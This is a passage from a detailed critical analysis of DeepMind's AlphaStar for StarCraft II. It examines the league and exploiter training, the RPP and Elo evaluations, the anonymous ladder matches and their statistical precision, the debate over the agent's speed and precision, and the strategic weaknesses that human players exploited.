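The e is probably not a misprint, since Czarnecki and colleagues, several of whom worked on AlphaStar, used the same formula to build an artificial game. But the formula does not describe wide gaps well. It predicts that the Elite bot, rated 603 points above a bot that never acts, would win only 82% of their games, when it should win practically all of them. The percentages from DeepMind's formula are therefore cautious estimates. They still suggest that main agents trained without any exploiters would win about a third of their games against main agents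 trained with both kinds.

### Relative population performance

The RPP figures suggest a much bigger difference, because RPP asks a harsher question. Because Elo cannot represent cycles, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proposed comparing whole populations instead. Every member of league A plays every member of league B, and the win rates fill a table P. Each league then picks a mixture of its members, and the two mixtures p and q form a Nash equilibrium. RPP is the result A can expect:

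```
RPP(A, B) = sum over all i, j of  p_i * P_ij * q_j
```

*NeuPL* (2022) explains the number as a guarantee that some mixture of A's members earns at least this much against every mixture of B's.

Suppose each league has two members, and A's win rates are as follows.

| | Against B1 | Against B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If A always sent A1, B would answer with B2 and A would win 20% of games. If A always sent A2, B would answer with B1 and A would win 40%. A does best by sending A1 30% of the time and A2 70%. It then wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 against B1 and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55 against B2, so B's choice makes no difference. B's best mixture is half and half, which holds both A1 and A2 to 0.55. The RPP is 55%, slightly in A's favour, since equal leagues would score 50%.

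The example also shows how a league can raise its RPP without any member getting better. A1 alone scores 20%, and adding A2 lifts the league to 55%, though A1 plays as before. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding members never lowers a population's score against any opposing population. Their theorem does not strictly apply to DeepMind's three leagues, because DeepMind trained them separately and the larger ones do not contain the smaller. But the RPP figures cover the exploiters as well as the main agents, so part of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from games the exploiters would win, although only the main agents were meant to play people.

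RPP can also miss differences between leagues. Balduzzi and colleagues describe populations that each contain a rock, a paper and a scissors. In some of these populations, the winning move beats the losing one more reliably than in others. They all tie by RPP because each can choose evenly among its three members, but the more reliable populations would win more often against an opponent who always plays rock.

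RPP compares two leagues, but Vinyals and colleagues also give only one figure per league and do not name the opponent. If all three leagues faced the same opponent, it cannot have been one of them, since a league scores exactly 50% against itself. It also cannot have been all three pooled together, since no part of a pool can score above 50% against the whole. The opponent was therefore either a fourth league or different for each figure, such as the other two leagues combined. The order of the three leagues is clear either way, but the opponent behind the 62% figure is unknown.

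Han and colleagues later handled this more carefully. They named their reference league, had every pair of agents play 100 games, and published separate RPPs for whole leagues and for main agents alone. In one of their comparisons, adding new kinds of exploiter barely changed the whole league's score but clearly raised the main agents' score. DeepMind's figures for whole leagues are therefore weak evidence about how exploitable its main agents were.

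### The test opponents and the missing comparisons

The Elo ratings do isolate the main agents. Of the 57 test agents, 40 were early main agents and league exploiters from the full run. These were strong opponents for an agent trained for 10 billion steps, because a main agent's twentieth copy had trained for 40 billion.

The choice of test agents favours the largest league, because its main agents had trained against league exploiters, which make up more than a third of the test set. The test exploiters came from a different run, so the main agents had never played those particular networks. But they had played others that started from the supervised agent and were trained to find weaknesses in the same way, so some of the 131 points from league exploiters may reflect familiarity with that kind of opponent. The 153 points from main exploiters are easier to trust, since the test set contains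 no main exploiters.

This also means that no test opponent had trained against the agent it was testing. The ratings show that main agents became stronger in general after training with exploiters. But exploiters were added to make it harder for a determined opponent to find a weakness in a main agent, and the ratings do not measure how much harder that became.

The leagues also used different amounts of compute, because every exploiter needs its own learner. If the small leagues kept the proportions of the full run, the largest used four learners and the smallest used one. The main agents trained for the same 10 billion steps in each league, so extra practice does not explain their gains. But the compute for four learners could instead train one main agent for four times as long, or four main agents side by side, and DeepMind reported neither comparison. It also did not report a league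 with league exploiters but no main exploiters, so the 131 points are what league exploiters add when main exploiters are already there. League exploiters might add more on their own if the two kinds find many of the same weaknesses.

The length of the run matters most for the exploiters. In 10 billion steps, a main exploiter that always trained to its deadline of 4 billion steps would complete two training periods and start a third. Its opponents were main agents that had trained for only a few days since starting from the supervised agent, so it needed little improvement to catch up after each reset. The ablation therefore measures exploiters at the stage of training when their task is easiest. By the end of the full run, the main agents had trained nineteen times as long, and an exploiter had to improve much more in the same 4 billion steps.

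### Three million cycles

No comparable experiment exists for the full run, because DeepMind trained the full league once. The remaining evidence comes from measurements of that league, the most detailed of which is its payoff matrix. DeepMind played about 130 million games between agents for its analysis of the league. Almost 900 players can form roughly 400,000 pairs, so an even spread would give over 300 games per pair, enough to measure a 70% win rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

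In the chart of the Protoss players, newer copies of the main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. The exploiters' results against one another show no such order. In the full matrix, Vinyals and colleagues counted roughly 3,000,000 cycles that include an exploiter and 200 that include only main agents.

The raw ratio of 15,000 to 1 exaggerates the contrast because far more trios include an exploiter. If the system copied each of the three main agents about 88 times, as its schedule implies, then main agents alone form about 3 million trios, and one in 15,000 is a cycle. The other trios number nearly 120 million, and about one in 40 is a cycle. Cycles are therefore still almost 400 times as common in trios that include an exploiter. This fits the agents' roles, since one specialist's attack often meets another's strength. Czarnecki and colleagues also observed that cycles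 emerged in the league as the two kinds of exploiter gradually joined it.

The number of cycles does not measure how many weaknesses the league found and repaired, because a successful repair leaves no cycle. Suppose an exploiter beats a main agent, and the main agent then learns the defence. The new copy of the main agent beats both the exploiter and its own older copy, and the exploiter still beats the older copy, so the three results are transitive. A cycle among the same three types of agent would arise if the main agent lost a defence. The exploiter would then beat the new copy, the new copy would beat the old one, and the old one would beat the exploiter.

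Cycles with two copies of the same main agent and one exploiter would thus be a good measure of forgetting. However, DeepMind's count combines them with cycles among three exploiters, which provide no information about the main agents. The count of 200 cycles among main agents shows that such cycles were rare, but not how often a main agent became vulnerable again to an attack it had learned to stop.

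Most of the matrix follows a simple order of strength. In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) represented each game as a network of strategies, with arrows pointing to the preferable strategy in each pair, and used statistics of these networks to map games by their structure. AlphaStar's league was among the strongly transitive games, far from rock-paper-scissors. They noted that such results depend on which agents are sampled. The same caution applies to the league's spinning-top shape.

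The league's Nash equilibrium is consistent with this. DeepMind recalculated it at each point of the run over all the players that existed by then, and nearly all the weight went to recent ones. For instance, copy 40 of a main agent entered the mixture on day 20, when it was created, and dropped out five days later because newer agents dominated it. Vinyals and colleagues conclude that the learning did not cycle or regress.

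Their conclusion holds only for the strategies in the league. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. Copy 40 might have had a good counter to an attack that no exploiter tried, and its successors could have lost that counter without changing the equilibrium.

DeepMind cites the exploiters' quickly changing armies as evidence that they searched widely, but armies are only a rough guide to strategies. DeepMind's chart tracks 17 types of Protoss unit and leaves out buildings, so a cannon rush would hardly show up in it. Two exploiters that built the same Stalkers may also have attacked quite different flaws in their opponents.

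### Seventeen held-out strategies

DeepMind tested the main agents against 17 opponents from outside the league, the strategy-following agents from the ablation. It called these validation agents and had trained them without exploiters. During the full run, each saved main agent played 160 games against each validation agent. The share of the 17 that each main agent beat in more than 80 games rose steadily.

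The chart's caption evidently swaps winner and loser, and the rise shows the main agents improving. In their preprint, Vinyals and colleagues wrote that the chart shows the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents, and that its increase demonstrates robustness. The published article in *Nature* kept that wording. Taken literally, an increase would mean the main agents were becoming less robust. But the chart's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten", and the main text describes the main agents as performing better against the held-out agents.

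The curve doesn't measure how well the main agent beats each strategy. A strategy counts as beaten once the main agent wins 81 of 160 games, so an agent that still loses 79 games to a cannon rush passes the test. A person who copied that rush would win about half the time, which is far too often for a solid defence. With only 17 strategies, each newly beaten one moves the curve by 6 points. The main agent also gets stronger in every respect over 44 days while the validation agents stay the same, so the curve would probably have risen somewhat in a league without exploiters.

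DeepMind slightly overstates the result by presenting it as robustness to "unseen strategies". The main agents had never played these 17 agents, but they had practised against one another while following plans drawn at random from human games. A cannon rush is a human plan, so they had very likely met some version of it. The check shows that their skill carried over to new opponents using familiar ideas, but not how they would cope with an idea absent from both the human data and the league.

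### Why the main exploiters got worse

DeepMind also rated every saved player of the full run against the entire league. The main agents' ratings climbed steadily for all three races, while the main exploiters' ratings fell over the run. Main exploiters restart from the same weights each time and have the same deadline, so their task must have become harder.

Vinyals and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the league was working and the main agents were growing more robust, and cite the validation agents as further support. On this reading, early exploiters could attack obvious weaknesses, such as an undefended ramp or a late detector. As the main agents fixed these, later exploiters had fewer weaknesses to attack and learned less from their games.

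The other explanation is that later exploiters ran out of training time before they could look for weaknesses. On the fourth day, a main agent had trained for about 17 billion steps, roughly four times an exploiter's 4 billion. By the last day, it had trained for about 48 times as many steps as an exploiter. If an exploiter spends most of its 22 hours catching up, it will lose whether or not the main agent has a weakness.

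Han and colleagues, who looked at the same payoff matrix, favour this explanation and argue that DeepMind should have used the main exploiters' computing time differently. They also point out that the league exploiters kept improving despite their resets, but this evidence is ambiguous because the two kinds of exploiter differed in more than one way. League exploiters had more time between resets, which suggests that the main exploiters lacked time, but they also trained against the whole league, including hundreds of weaker copies they could learn from.

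The rating is a poor measure of what a main exploiter adds, because the exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents, while its rating reflects its results against all opponents. An exploiter with one very effective strategy against the Zerg agent and no other strengths would have a low rating but still do what the league needs. A more direct measure would be each main exploiter's win rate against its targets when the system copied it, plotted over the 44 days. DeepMind published no such curve, and a falling one would not settle the matter, because it would be consistent with both explanations.

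Both could be partly true, and evidence from outside the run suggests that lack of time or a poor search explains at least some of the decline. Huang and colleagues got more out of their exploiters by giving each a human plan to follow. This narrower search could only have helped if the main agent still had weaknesses that the wider search was missing. Cannon rushes later beat AlphaStar on the public ladder, which also suggests that its exploiters had missed some weaknesses.

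To separate the two explanations, one could freeze a late main agent and train new exploiters against it, starting from the supervised weights, for much longer than 4 billion steps. Repeating the test with copies from earlier weeks would show how hard the main agents were to exploit at each stage. A second group of exploiters could start as copies of the frozen agent, so they would already have its ordinary skills and could spend all their training on finding something that beats it.

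| Measurement | If the main agents became robust | If the exploiters ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of successive main exploiters | Falls | Falls |
| Win rate of a new exploiter against the final agent after 4 billion steps | Low | Low |
| The same after 40 billion steps | Stays low | Climbs towards what early exploiters achieved |
| Win rate of an exploiter that starts as a copy of the final agent | Stays near 50% | Rises well above 50% |

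DeepMind's published measurements cover only the first row. Vinyals and colleagues do not report training an exploiter at length against the finished agents, and they acknowledge that AlphaStar's matches against people did not directly measure how it would hold up under repeated play. They could have run this test by training against a final main agent, just as they trained against fixed opponents to compare learning methods.

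Training these exploiters would have taken little compute compared with the league. At 50,000 steps a second, one learner takes a little over nine days to process 40 billion steps. One such exploiter for each of the three final agents would take about 28 learner-days, or about 5% of the 528 learner-days that the league's twelve learners used in 44 days.

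## Testing the finished agents on the public ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind began entering AlphaStar in ranked one-on-one matches, which players call the ladder, on Blizzard's European servers. Apart from the games against TLO and MaNa, all the evidence so far has come from programs playing each other. On the ladder, the main agents played people who did not know their opponent was a program.

### Blind matches

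Players could volunteer by clicking a button in the game, according to Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, and Vinyals and colleagues report that most did. The normal matchmaking system then paired AlphaStar with opponents, and the result changed the player's rating as in any other game. AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted its opponents to use their "usual mix of strategies". The agents did not learn from these games, so each version stayed the same throughout its test.

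The agents used the camera view, were limited to 22 actions in five seconds, and played on four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed its pool of seven ranked maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four that remained instead of retraining. Human players may also exclude maps as long as they keep at least four, so this gave the agents little special advantage. Each agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

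DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar for each race. The supervised agents played 30 games each, the main agents played 60 each after 27 days in the league, and the final agents played another 30 each after 44 days, for a total of 360 games across the three races.

### How players found the accounts

The 27-day agents started on new, unrated accounts, one for each race. By late July, players on Reddit had picked out three suspicious accounts with "barcode" names, strings of capital I's and small L's that look alike. Gong (2019), in *Where's AlphaStar?*, reported that each had played 60 games and that they had won 53, 53 and 52. Many people play under barcodes, so the names were weak evidence. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed that the accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

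The replays also contained clues. Strong players assign units to control groups, which they can select quickly with a key. These accounts never did, because AlphaStar selects units directly from a list. Korzekwa describes how the Dutch streamer Lowko beat an opponent who behaved oddly near the end, then watched the replay and saw that it had used no control groups. Korzekwa found no clear case of a player recognising AlphaStar during a game, so the matches may have stayed mostly blind.

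Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games, and that they halted the test while the agents' ratings were still rising. The midpoint result, which placed the agents in the top 0.5% of players, therefore probably understates their strength. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, switched between them regularly, and gave them starting ratings drawn at random from the midpoint estimates. Battle.net's running rating for an account therefore could not be used to judge an agent, so DeepMind calculated the final ratings itself.

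### Ratings from thirty games

DeepMind used Blizzard's own model, in which a player rated r beats an opponent rated r_i with probability

```
P(win) = Φ((r − r_i) / 568)
```

Φ is the same bell-curve function as in DeepMind's Elo approximation. For each agent, DeepMind chose the r that made the agent's 30 results most probable. As a check, DeepMind applied the method to TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with his Battle.net average of 6,336.

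| Final agent | All opponents | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 (25 wins in 30) | 6,196 (11 in 14) | no rating (4 in 4) | 6,297 (10 in 12) |
| Terran | 6,048 (18 in 30) | 5,991 (4 in 8) | 6,209 (4 in 7) | 5,971 (10 in 15) |
| Zerg | 5,835 (18 in 30) | 5,755 (8 in 14) | 5,531 (5 in 10) | 6,500 (5 in 6) |

The Protoss agent has no rating against Terran because it won all four games, and the method sets no upper limit on the rating of a player who never loses. The Terran and Zerg agents both won 60% of their games, but the Terran agent met stronger opponents. That win rate implies a rating about 144 points above the opposition, so the Terran agent's opponents averaged roughly 5,900 and the Zerg agent's roughly 5,700.

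All three AlphaStar agents reached Grandmaster level. DeepMind's headline figure, that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, is based on the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The Protoss agent ranked above 99.93% of them, the Terran agent above 99.86% and the Zerg agent above 99.76%. Grandmaster has 200 places in each region, about 0.22% of 90,000, so the Zerg agent was right at the edge of that league.

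Thirty games are too few to measure a win rate precisely. Winning 18 of 30 is compatible with a true win rate of about 42% to 75%, and winning 25 of 30 with about 66% to 93% (95% confidence intervals). The Terran agent's true rating could therefore be anywhere from about 5,800 to 6,300, so the test can't show whether it was better than the Zerg agent. Results for individual matchups are even less precise. The Zerg agent's 5 wins in 6 games against other Zerg players are compatible with a true win rate of 44% to 97%.

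DeepMind had consulted Blizzard and professional players, who thought 60 games would be enough to estimate a new professional-level player's rating to within 50 points. That seems optimistic, because under Blizzard's formula 60 games against equal opponents leave a standard error of about 90 points, and reducing it to 50 takes about 200 games. But even if the Zerg agent's true rating were 250 points lower than estimated, the agent would still be above about 99.5% of ranked players.

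Ladder ratings are too imprecise to show what the last 17 days in the league added. In *AlphaStar paper is out*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, a player lists midpoint ratings of 6,066 for Protoss, 5,621 for Terran and 5,920 for Zerg. By these figures, the Protoss agent then gained 209 points and the Terran agent 427, while the Zerg agent lost 85, which is well within the margin of error.

Win rates alone would be even more misleading. The midpoint agents won 158 of their 180 games and the final agents only 61 of 90, because the midpoint agents started on new accounts and faced weaker opponents at first. By a count of Liu's game list, the final agents won 38 of 45 games against players in Master, the league below Grandmaster, but only 23 of 42 against Grandmasters. The Protoss agent beat Grandmasters in 11 of 14 games and the Terran agent in only 5 of 15. AlphaStar lost to all three of its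 unranked opponents, two of whom Liu judged to be of Grandmaster strength. One of the Protoss agent's wins came when the opponent quit after one second.

### How much of the rating was strategy

A rating reflects everything that helps a player win games, including quick and accurate control of units. If AlphaStar controlled its units better than any human could, its wins are weaker evidence that it planned well.

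TLO, who had helped to set the limits, wrote in a statement in the paper that AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman". He also noticed that it didn't always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. His opinion is expert but not independent, because he was a member of the team and an author of the paper.

DeepMind's measurements support him on speed. StarCraft II counts effective actions per minute, which leaves out redundant clicks. AlphaStar averaged 187 with Protoss, 183 with Terran and 211 with Zerg, slightly more than its human opponents' 165, 174 and 205, but its bursts were slower than theirs. An experiment in the same small setup as the league ablations suggests that the number of actions mattered little. An agent trained with half the usual action limit reached an Elo rating of 1,536, compared with 1,540 for the full limit. Cutting the limit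 to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Doubling it also lowered the rating, to 1,411, possibly because the agent then focused more on unit control and less on varied strategies.

Liu objects that AlphaStar's actions were more useful than a person's. In the Protoss games, camera movements made up 49% of the opponents' operations but only 32% of the agent's. Liu subtracts these shares from each side's effective actions per minute and concludes that the agent issued 58% more effective commands, 124 per minute against 78. This figure is probably too high because, according to DeepMind, the game's action counter already excludes camera movements. Without the subtraction, Liu's averages are 182 and 154, a lead of 18%.

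The objection about precision is harder to answer, because limiting the number of actions does not make them less accurate, and AlphaStar never selects the wrong unit by accident. Liu describes a game in which Zerglings attacked the agent's workers and the units overlapped on the screen. A person would probably have retreated, but AlphaStar fought back with the workers, pulled out each injured one in time and lost none.

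AlphaStar also played through a simulated camera, which covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. For enemies outside it, the agent received only their owner, type and position, but it could see and select its own units anywhere on the map. For enemies in view, it received exact facts, such as armour upgrades and the time until a weapon could fire again, which people have to infer or remember. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge these advantages but think the agent hardly used them, because it had learned its habits from people. The camera still handicapped the agent. In tests against the built-in Elite bot, supervised agents won 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it.

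DeepMind answered the complaint about speed fairly well and the complaint about precision only in part. Precision affects what the ratings mean, because an agent that usually wins fights between equal armies can win games with a worse plan. Liu found that once AlphaStar had gathered a large, mixed army, it was almost never at a disadvantage in battle. A person with ordinary control would need better decisions to reach the Terran agent's rating of 6,048, so the agent's judgement may have been that of a lower-rated player. Liu proposes making some of an agent's commands, for example 5%, go wrong. Comparing its ratings with and without these errors would show how many points came from precision.

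### Strength against strangers

AlphaStar's ladder rating reflects its average results against the opponents it happens to meet. Even a perfectly fair rating would not show how easily a determined opponent could beat it, because exploitability depends on the worst-case opponent. Vinyals and colleagues chose blind matches to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions, and write that these "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

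Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games, but one opponent in a hundred knows an attack that always beats it. This lowers its win rate to 59.4% and its rating by about 9 points. Over 30 games, there is a 74% chance that it never faces the attack. If the attack became common knowledge, the agent could lose every game with the same weights.

Human ratings are less fragile, because a player who keeps losing to one trick learns to stop it. The 200 or so players at the top also meet one another often, so their ratings partly reflect how they do against people who know their style. AlphaStar's opponents had no chance to learn its style. In the forum thread, one player argued that the agents needed to play thousands of games before anyone could begin to profile them. Another called the ratings "a high water mark" and expected them to drop quickly once players knew what they were up against. That player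 also thought it fair to study AlphaStar's replays, since the agents had learned from human ones.

These are anonymous opinions without data, but Liu's list shows that an opponent could have learned a lot by preparing. In 28 of its 30 games, the Zerg agent built a second base early and then attacked with Ravagers, a kind of mobile artillery. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not encountered.

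### A test of repeated play

A test of resistance to exploitation would reverse most of the ladder's conditions.

| | Ladder test | Repeated-play test |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Usually a new one each game | The same person throughout |
| What the opponent knows | Nothing about who is playing | The agent's identity, with replays of all its earlier games |
| Games per opponent | Usually one | 100 |
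| Agent | Fixed weights | Fixed weights |
| Result | A rating | The change in win rate from the first games to the last |

For example, DeepMind could have recruited ten Grandmasters with ratings close to one agent's, had each play it 100 times with the ladder's maps and limits, and paid them for each win. At ten minutes a game, the test would take about 170 hours of play. The first ten games of each series would give 100 games, and the last ten would give another 100. If the agent won 60 of the first 100 and 20 of the last 100, its rating would have dropped by about 620 points even though the agent itself had not changed.

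Some decline is normal, since people also get better at beating a familiar human. The Grandmasters would therefore have to play a second series against professionals of the same rating, to show how much more the agent declines. The organisers could then teach the most successful plan to players who had not taken part. If they also won with it, the plan's success would come from a weakness in the agent rather than the skill of the person who found it.

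A flat curve would be good evidence that league training had worked, but it would not prove that the agents had no weaknesses, because ten people might overlook one. Human players would complement the trained exploiters because they can reason about an opponent. DeepMind published the ladder replays and pseudocode for the training methods but not the trained networks, so outsiders could study the agents but not play a long series against them.

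## Weaknesses that human players found

Most of AlphaStar's ladder opponents met it only once, but anyone could study the published replays. Two days after the October 2019 paper came out, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention in California, could also play against AlphaStar, this time knowing who their opponent was. Nobody could practise against it at home, because DeepMind released no trained agent.

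Liu went through the 90 replays of the final agents, 30 for each race, and wrote a line or two about each game. These notes are one observer's judgements, but they cover wins as well as losses, so readers can count how often a weakness mattered. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later article that also analyses the replays, lists limitations in the program's strategic view, reasoning, scouting, changes in tactics and planning. Many of the other observations come from *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong by a long-time viewer of StarCraft II, and from the comments under it.

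### Open bases and misplaced buildings

The agents that beat TLO in 2018 often left their bases open, and the final version still did this. A commenter on the LessWrong post described a game where the Terran agent built supply depots at the front of its base, as a human would, but left a gap. The agent raised the depots only after enemy units had run through. It had evidently learned both actions from human games without learning their shared purpose.

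The agents also had trouble with opponents' walls. In a game against an unranked Terran player, the Zerg agent was ahead but never attacked. Its army wandered around outside the enemy base because supply depots blocked the way in. Liu thinks the agent did not know where the base was, since it had not sent a flying unit to look. The Terran agent's Hellions, which are fast attack vehicles, also circled outside a Protoss player's blocked entrance. AlphaStar lost both games. If the league's agents seldom built proper walls, they would have had little practice getting past them.

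The best-known building mistake is in the replay `AlphaStarMid_042_TvT`. The Terran agent had trapped its newly built units between its own factories. Terran factories can lift off and fly, but the agent destroyed one instead and began rebuilding it before the units had left. The midpoint version of AlphaStar played this game, and Liu noted no similar trap in the final games.

The final agents made other mistakes of this kind. Terran players cannot build on Creep, the ground cover that spreads around Zerg buildings. In one game, a Zerg player spread it over the site of the Terran agent's next base. Between 10:49 and 14:30 on the game clock, the agent kept ordering a new base or a defensive turret there, but every order failed. Liu noticed this habit in two games, both of which AlphaStar lost. In a third loss, a worker was standing where the Zerg agent wanted to put its Roach Warren, the building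 it needs for Roaches and for the Ravagers it relied on in nearly every game. The construction failed, and the agent never tried again.

The LessWrong post suggests that building placement is hard to learn because the position of any one building rarely matters much, even though the layout of the whole base matters a great deal when an army attacks. An agent that learns from wins and losses therefore gets almost no signal about a single misplaced factory.

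### Rushes and scouting

AlphaStar's most damaging weakness was against rushes in which the opponent put up buildings in or near AlphaStar's base. It won four of the 18 such games mentioned in Liu's notes.

| What the opponent built | Games | AlphaStar's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Photon Cannons (Protoss) | 9 | 2 |
| Barracks or Bunkers (Terran) | 7 | 2 |
| Spine Crawlers (Zerg defensive buildings) | 2 | 0 |
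| No such rush mentioned | 72 | 57 |

The notes probably exaggerate the contrast, because short descriptions are more likely to include a rush that decided the game than one that failed with little effect. But the gap between 22% and 79% is wide, and these rushes account for 14 of AlphaStar's 29 losses.

The Protoss agent had learned to attack cannons with its workers, but it struggled when buildings blocked their path. A Protoss player can only place a cannon near a Pylon, which supplies it with power. In one game, the agent beat off a careless cannon rush. In another, the opponent placed two Pylons in a narrow space with a cannon between them. The agent correctly sent its workers to attack, but the obstacles split them up and they could not destroy the cannon in time. The agent held on with an Immortal and two Shield Batteries, which recharge its units' shields, until the opponent's Oracles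 killed its workers. A third opponent blocked the path with three Pylons and wiped out the workers. The Zerg agent did worse, losing four of its five games against cannons.

Better scouting would have helped the agents. According to Liu, the Zerg agent never sent a worker to scout in 30 games and relied on its Overlords, flying units that move much more slowly. The Terran agent scouted only against other Terrans, and only around its own base, looking for hidden Barracks. The Protoss agent scouted in every game against Terran and Zerg players except one that ended after a second, but Liu records no scouting in its games against other Protoss players, the only opponents who can build cannons. Huang and colleagues, who also watched the replays, blame the losses to cannon rushes on this lack of scouting.

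Scouting alone would not have been enough. In one game, the Protoss agent's scout showed that its Zerg opponent had not built a second base, and the agent saw three Zerg workers leave their base. A strong human player would read this as a rush, but the agent did not respond and lost to Spine Crawlers. The Terran agent found an opponent's hidden Barracks in one game and still lost. In another game, it saw hidden Barracks, built a Bunker at once and won.

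The agents gathered some information about enemy buildings. According to a LessWrong commenter who had watched Vinyals and TLO discuss the games on a StarCraft talk show, the two pointed to an agent checking for a particular Zerg building. They also said that scouting was one of AlphaStar's weaker skills and that this held back its other strategies.

### Invisible and flying units

In a game against the Protoss agent, a Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which attack from underground and are invisible without a detector. For several minutes, the agent's army advanced, took losses, retreated and advanced again. According to Liu's note on the game, the agent had a detector, an Observer, but did not replace it when it died. Liu asks whether 200 years' worth of games had taught the agent that invisible units call for a detector. The agent could respond to invisible units, since it had an Observer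 in this game and an earlier version had built Observers promptly when it met MaNa's Dark Templars.

The Zerg agent was close to winning another game when its Terran opponent switched to Battlecruisers, large warships that can teleport across the map. The Battlecruisers appeared in AlphaStar's bases, killed workers and Overlords, and teleported away. The agent could not counter them as their number grew, and near the end it was flying its Overlords, which cannot attack, into the enemy fleet. The Terran agent also struggled against a Protoss player whose four Tempests, flying units with a very long range, killed its forces one by one.

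Air power did not always beat the agents. The Zerg agent beat another Terran who attacked with a single Battlecruiser, and the Protoss and Terran agents each beat a Zerg player who used Mutalisks, which are fast flying raiders. The agents' losses to aircraft came late in a game, when the aircraft were strong or numerous.

### Long games

According to the LessWrong post, the whole league was weak in the late game because its Zerg agents had settled on early attacks. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a Zerg who defended well, built a large economy and won with advanced units. The post concludes that both should be weaker against human Zerg players than against the other races.

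The ladder ratings only partly agree. The Protoss agent's rating was higher against Zerg players than against Protoss players. The Terran agent did worse against Zerg than against Terran, but about equally well against Zerg and Protoss. Each matchup had too few games for these differences to be reliable.

Game length provides another test. Liu's tables list how many operations the agent issued in each game, a rough measure of the game's length. The table below compares each agent's ten longest games by this measure with its other twenty.

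| Agent | Wins in the ten longest games | Wins in the other twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 8 | 17 |
| Terran | 2 | 16 |
| Zerg | 4 | 14 |

The Protoss agent did about as well in long games as in short ones, while the Terran agent lost most of its long games. The Terran agent's record fits the LessWrong explanation, but stronger opponents are also more likely to survive its early attacks and reach a long game. Six of the ten opponents in its longest games were Grandmasters, and Liu judged a seventh, who was unranked, to be equally strong. In some of these games the agent was behind from the start and lost slowly. In one, a Protoss player's cannon rush failed but still kept the agent from expanding for a long time.

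One of the long losses was to a Zerg player who repelled every raid and finished the game with Ultralisks, the largest Zerg ground units. Liu calls this opponent "Sierra", the world's top player, but very likely means Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion.

### Repeating a plan that has failed

Liu found that AlphaStar usually had one plan and no backup. The Protoss agent opened with Adepts (light raiders) followed by Oracles in 27 of its 30 games, whatever the opponent's race. When an air raid achieved little, the agents tended to repeat it. A Terran agent that lost its second base would try to build another far away, where its workers were easy to kill. However, a hidden distant base gave the Terran agent the economic lead in at least two of its wins.

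The manoeuvre MaNa used to beat the prototype in January's live broadcast still worked on the final Zerg agent, even though the league had run for 44 days with permanent exploiters. One opponent kept the agent's army busy for a long time by carrying two Archons, powerful Protoss fighters, around in a Warp Prism, then won the final battle. Another won the same way with two Immortals, though a cannon rush had already damaged AlphaStar's economy in that game.

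The agents also handled base trades badly. In a base trade, both players attack each other's buildings at the same time, and the first to lose all of theirs loses the game. Liu describes a game in which AlphaStar's army and workers took up 135 places of its population limit, while the opponent's took up 38. The opponent destroyed buildings faster and kept some of their own hidden. AlphaStar lost because its units roamed the map without finding the hidden buildings and it did not construct one of its own in a hidden spot.

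### The games at BlizzCon

BlizzCon attendees could play AlphaStar on computers that Blizzard set up in the arcade area on 1 and 2 November 2019, according to Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019). The article called the program nearly impossible to beat. *Take That, Humans!*, a newsletter item from the following week, described players standing in line "to get walloped". Neither piece includes a score.

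In comments on LessWrong, the post's writer reported that the newest version of AlphaStar had beaten Serral in four games out of five. It played three of the games as Protoss, its strongest race, and won them with an excellent economy and precise control of several Disruptors at once. It also left gaps between its buildings, through which Zerg units reached its workers, and in one game it lost a whole army of unsuitable units before narrowly winning. As Zerg it won with a single early attack, which the writer thought Serral could have stopped by playing more cautiously.

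Serral won the game in which AlphaStar played Terran. The agent did not wall off its base and built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. When Serral's late-game army destroyed them, AlphaStar kept building the same units until it lost. The game showed most of the weaknesses seen on the ladder. MaNa had complained in January that AlphaStar was similarly stubborn about moving on to better units.

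The original post accused DeepMind of giving up on StarCraft while appearing to claim victory. The author withdrew that accusation after the games against the world champion, but kept the criticism of AlphaStar's strategy.

Another commenter pointed to a streamer who had played AlphaStar at the same event and won seven games to three. Like Serral, the streamer had no warm-up and used unfamiliar equipment. The commenter thought the streamer had "pretty much got AlphaStar figured out by the end" and would win more than 90% of another hundred games. Ten games are too few to support that forecast, since the result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Still, Serral was the much better StarCraft player and did worse, which suggests that beating AlphaStar may depend heavily on knowing its habits. The two may also have faced different races and chosen different strategies,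 so a reliable comparison would need a controlled series of repeated games.

### Why the exploiters missed these weaknesses

DeepMind had built nine exploiters to find flaws like these before human players did. Critics and later researchers have suggested several reasons why the exploiters missed them, and each reason explains some of the weaknesses better than others.

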